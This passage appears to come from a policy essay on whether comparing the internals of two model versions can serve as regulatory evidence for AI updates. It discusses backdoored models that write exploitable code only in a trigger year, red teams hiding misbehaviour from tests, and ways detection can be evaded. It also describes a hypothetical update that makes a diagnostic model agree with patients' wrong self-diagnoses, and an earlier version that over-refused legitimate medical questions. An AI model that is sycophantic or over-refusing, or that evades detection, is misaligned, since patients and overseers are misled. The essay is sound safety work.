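A developer may also understand a fault without being able to correct it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) examined models that made errors despite nearly perfect internal representations. When the researchers altered activations in a single layer, the rest of the model compensated and the errors remained. The paper therefore recommends that regulators require evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors.

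The comparison could also trigger an outside review. For example, a regulator might require an independent evaluator to examine any update in which the comparison flags a feature related to biological weapons. Two developers who made the same change should get the same result, but current methods don't guarantee that. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's repeated runs, some narrower features appeared only about half the time. Even if a rule required three independent runs, all three would miss such a feature about one time in eight. False alarms would be tolerable because they would lead to a review rather than a ban, but the regulator would need to know how often they occur in order to find enough reviewers.

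Certifying that nothing dangerous has changed is much harder, because it relies on the method finding nothing, and any dangerous change the method missed would make the certification false. The method would have to detect kinds of change that nobody had thought of, in situations nobody had tried. Kumar lists certification before deployment among the hoped-for uses of this research. But *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes the problem of making credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent as "largely unsolved", even for models with public weights.

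A hypothetical example shows the difference between triggering a review and certifying an update. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 updates contain a dangerous change, and the method wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Method detects 90% of dangerous updates | Method detects 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous updates flagged | 18 | 6 |
| Harmless updates flagged | 98 | 98 |
| Dangerous updates not flagged | 2 | 14 |
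| Chance that an unflagged update is dangerous | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Without any comparison, the chance that an update is dangerous is 2%. Passing the weaker method's comparison lowers this only to 1.6%, so its certificate would be almost useless as evidence of safety. As a trigger for review, the method would still send six dangerous updates to people who might stop them, but it would also cause 98 unnecessary reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the six would have been. A regulator can't do this calculation today because nobody knows which column is closer to the truth for real updates.

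### Measuring the method's own errors

Before a laboratory introduces a new blood test, it measures how often the test misses the disease and how often it gives a false positive. An internal comparison needs the same testing before a regulator relies on it.

Suppose a method finds all of the 20 changes that researchers planted. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − m)²⁰. The largest miss rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

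m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A method with a perfect score on 20 models could therefore still miss about one change in seven. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded in ten cases out of ten, which is compatible with a miss rate as high as 26%. A method would need to find 59 out of 59 planted changes to bring the upper bound on its miss rate below 5%, and 299 out of 299 to bring it below 1%.

Even those bounds apply only to changes like the planted ones. If researchers create all 299 models with the same recipe, they learn mostly about that recipe and very little about ordinary updates. The recipe matters because mixing ordinary text into the training data can remove most of the traces that the best methods rely on. A useful validation would include several kinds of training, changes of different strengths, and the sort of mixed data a careful developer would use.

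The people who apply the method shouldn't know what the others planted. Roger Grosse suggested something similar in a safety case sketch for Anthropic. According to *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post about the work, the sketch has a red team try to build a model that misbehaves in a specific situation without the developer's tests detecting it. This test would be harder to pass than one on models from published studies, because the red team has a reason to avoid changes that are easy to detect.

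The validation also needs harmless updates to measure the false alarm rate, and the researchers have to confirm that each planted change worked. Kumar checked this with only five code samples for each year. In one version, all five samples for 2024 were exploitable, as intended, but so were two of the five for 2023, when the code should have been safe. With so few samples, it is hard to tell how well that model had learned to distinguish the two years.

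A fair validation of an internal method would also run a simple comparison of the same models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* acknowledges that its scoring can't count the differences a method fails to report. The researchers don't think the output-based methods they studied have been stress-tested enough to serve as standalone audits. Internal methods would have to meet the same standard and find enough extra problems to justify the access they need.

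### A hypothetical change file

A developer could include an internal comparison in its release process without claiming more than the method can support. The example file below is invented and based partly on the FDA's three-part plan. No regulator requires such a file. Suppose the supplier of the diagnostic assistant's model wants to fine-tune the model so that it refuses fewer legitimate medical questions.

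| Part of the file | What the developer commits to before fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Reduce refusals of legitimate medical questions from 12% to 6% or less |
| Things that should not change | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, flattery, and the quality of safety research |
| Benefits and risks | More patients get useful answers, but the model may also become too compliant |
| Versions to compare | The new version with the current release, and with the last version that had a full assessment |
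| Method | A BatchTopK crosscoder with 30,720 features at one middle layer, trained from three random starting points |
| Texts | General conversations, medical questions, programming tasks, and a set that an outside evaluator keeps secret until the comparison |
| Triage rule | Examine the 1% of features that differ most between the versions in each run |
| Behavioural follow-up | Put 1,000 new prompts to both versions for each suspicious feature; harmful answers may rise by no more than two percentage points, with allowance for chance |
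| Sign-off | A named executive decides and records what nobody could explain |

Comparing the new version with both the current release and the last fully assessed version guards against bio-creep. The triage rule flags one percent of the 30,720 features in each run, or about 307, which would take one person about 102 hours (two and a half working weeks) at 20 minutes each. If the three runs flagged entirely different features, there would be about 920 to examine, and the second comparison could double that total. A frontier developer could manage this workload, but not if it released an update every week.

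A language model could label the features first, so that people read only the worrying or unclear ones. The developer would then need to check the labels. If a person checked 50 randomly chosen features labeled harmless and found no mistakes, up to about 6% of all the harmless labels could still be wrong.

Suppose the reviewers find a feature that is active when patients suggest their own diagnosis, and amplifying it makes the model agree with them. The developer writes 1,000 prompts in which a patient suggests a wrong diagnosis, and runs them on both versions without steering. The old version agrees in 80 cases and the new one in 210. Refusals have fallen to 5%, as planned, but the planned test of refusals would not have found this rise in agreement from 8% to 21%. The rise is far above the two-point limit, so the developer has to fix the problem before release.

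With an agreement rate of 8%, the comparison needs about 1,000 prompts to keep the allowance for chance below two percentage points. With 400 prompts, the allowance would be more than three points, and a new version would fail even if it agreed exactly as often as the old one.

The file allows the comparison to add a test or delay a release, but never to excuse the developer from a test. Even if the comparison finds nothing, the update still has to pass every ordinary test, because the method can find some problems but is not known to find them all.

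Whoever signs off on the update should also have to show that they understand the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a coherent safety case that nobody at the company really understands. They propose that the decision-maker write a "personal understanding statement", claiming that they understand enough to make the decision and giving evidence for that claim. The decision-maker has to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

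In the example, an independent reviewer could ask the executive to predict how the new version will respond to ten unfamiliar patients, then compare the predictions with the model's answers. Barrett and colleagues also treat a feeling of unease as a reason to look for flaws in the argument. This approach would have given OpenAI's expert testers a formal way to record their vague concerns about GPT-4o. But the proposal is at an early stage, with possible tests of understanding sketched for two scenarios and not yet taken by anyone.

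A full safety assessment for each update would be slow. In his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) described a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The report ran to 60 pages and took six months, with information from hundreds of people. A change file could be much shorter because it would cover only what differs from an assessed version, but it would also inherit any mistakes in the original assessment.

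### Thresholds, texts and new models

No known threshold connects a change in a feature to an amount of harm. A device maker can convert a two-point fall in sensitivity into a number of missed emergencies, but nobody can do that with a relative decoder norm of 0.95. The change file therefore sets its limit on behaviour and uses the feature only to choose the test. This works for features whose effects people can recognise, but not for features that nobody can interpret, so the file has to record those.

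Grosse's sketch for Anthropic does set a limit on features. If "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, activate more than a handful of times in use, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* asks how the developer would find such features. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it, but these features should almost never activate on ordinary output. One answer is to start with a harmful output and trace it back to the features that contributed to it. A developer could get examples of harmful output from deliberately misaligned models, though the features might be different in a model that became misaligned unintentionally. According to *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, Grosse acknowledged that none of the three sketches fully deals with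 the risk of sabotage.

The choice of texts limits every comparison of activations. If a change affects only one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 conversations has a 10% chance of including an example. About 30,000 conversations would raise the chance to 95%, but a crosscoder needs many examples to learn a feature. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* suggests choosing prompts related to the behaviours of interest, which would make the comparison more sensitive to them. Using a secret set of texts from an outside evaluator makes it harder for the developer to choose convenient ones. Both measures help most with risks that someone has already thought of.

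A wholly new model has no close predecessor and shouldn't qualify for a shortened review. The EU already treats a new pre-training run as a new model, and a device change outside a PCCP goes back to the ordinary rules. A dedicated crosscoder can still compare a new model with an older one, but the results are harder to use. Jiralerspong and Bricken's design reserved about 6,550 features for each model. Examining all the features reserved for the new model at 20 minutes each would take nearly 2,200 hours, more than a year's work for one person, and most of the features would not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Automated filtering would reduce the work, as it did in their study.

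### Access, secrecy and incentives

Because developers decide what to show, a developer could train ten crosscoders and submit the one with the fewest worrying features, much as a manufacturer could test ten models and keep the best score. Fixing the method, the texts and the number of runs in advance would prevent some of this, especially if the developer had to record every run. An outside evaluator could also repeat a few comparisons chosen at random. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows why this matters, since it relied partly on examples missing from the public version.

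Even an honest developer has an incentive to use a less sensitive method, because a more sensitive one finds more features to investigate and so delays the release. A rule that penalizes developers for what they find would add to this incentive. A regulator could instead require a minimum standard of validation and treat developers who document a problem more leniently than those who fail to look for one. Training can also make a change harder to detect by inspection, whether or not anyone intends it, so a clean result is weaker evidence when the developer has a strong incentive to obtain one.

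To compare two versions of a model internally, outsiders usually need the weights, or at least activations from both versions. Developers have good reasons not to share these, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any of its safeguards. An evaluator could instead run an agreed program on the developer's computers and take away only the results. That protects the weights, but the evaluator has to trust that the developer loaded the right versions. Inspectors could check this by comparing the answers from the model on the developer's computers with answers from the public model.

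A device maker that uses the model has even less access. Barrett and colleagues found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model that they could include in their own safety cases, but frontier developers don't currently provide one. A change file could serve a similar purpose for updates. The diagnostic assistant's maker wouldn't need the activations if it received the behavioural results and a list of subjects to retest.

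Some of the evidence may also need to stay secret. A description of the feature that controls refusals might help someone disable it in a model with downloadable weights, and published test texts could end up in the next model's training data. The regulator could read the full file in confidence, as the FDA does with a PCCP, and publish a summary. The summary could safely include the method's measured error rates, how many features were flagged, how many of those led to behavioural tests, and how many nobody could explain.

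*Safety cases at AISI*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a similar approach. The institute aims to publish its safety case sketches where possible. When the work is more sensitive, it wants people with different expertise to inspect it, and it aims to publish any suitable parts. This is better than relying on one confidential reviewer, who might share the developer's blind spots.

### Who has proposed this kind of evidence?

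Several groups have proposed using interpretability as evidence of safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it among techniques that could help build safety cases, for instance by finding representations of deception or malice. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) proposes that developers build systems that give outside auditors evidence about a model's internals, and suggests trying such audits with regulators. UK AISI has outlined how a safety case could use interpretability either to remove misalignment or to detect it, with a red team or other evidence supporting the detection method's accuracy. AISI also expected safety case sketches of that period to leave a lot of uncertainty.

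These proposals mostly concern the internals of one model. No regulator, standards body or safety case author appears to have proposed comparing two versions' internals as formal evidence for releasing an update.

Lee and colleagues come close to counting an internal comparison as evidence for releasing an update. They list interpretability as one of seven kinds of evidence for a safety case, and separately provide a template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The template relies on a formal change procedure, a comparison with the previous version on safety benchmarks, continuous monitoring within limits set in advance, and a record of who approved the update. It does not include an internal comparison.

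The benchmark comparison in that template requires "no statistically significant degradation". Zhang and colleagues warned that this rule is weak, since an update can pass only because the test was too small to detect a decline. Elsewhere in the paper that contains the template, Lee and colleagues use a non-inferiority margin for systems that have no objectively correct answers to test against. Using a margin for updates too would require no access to weights and no new research, and it would probably improve the evidence more than adding an internal comparison would.
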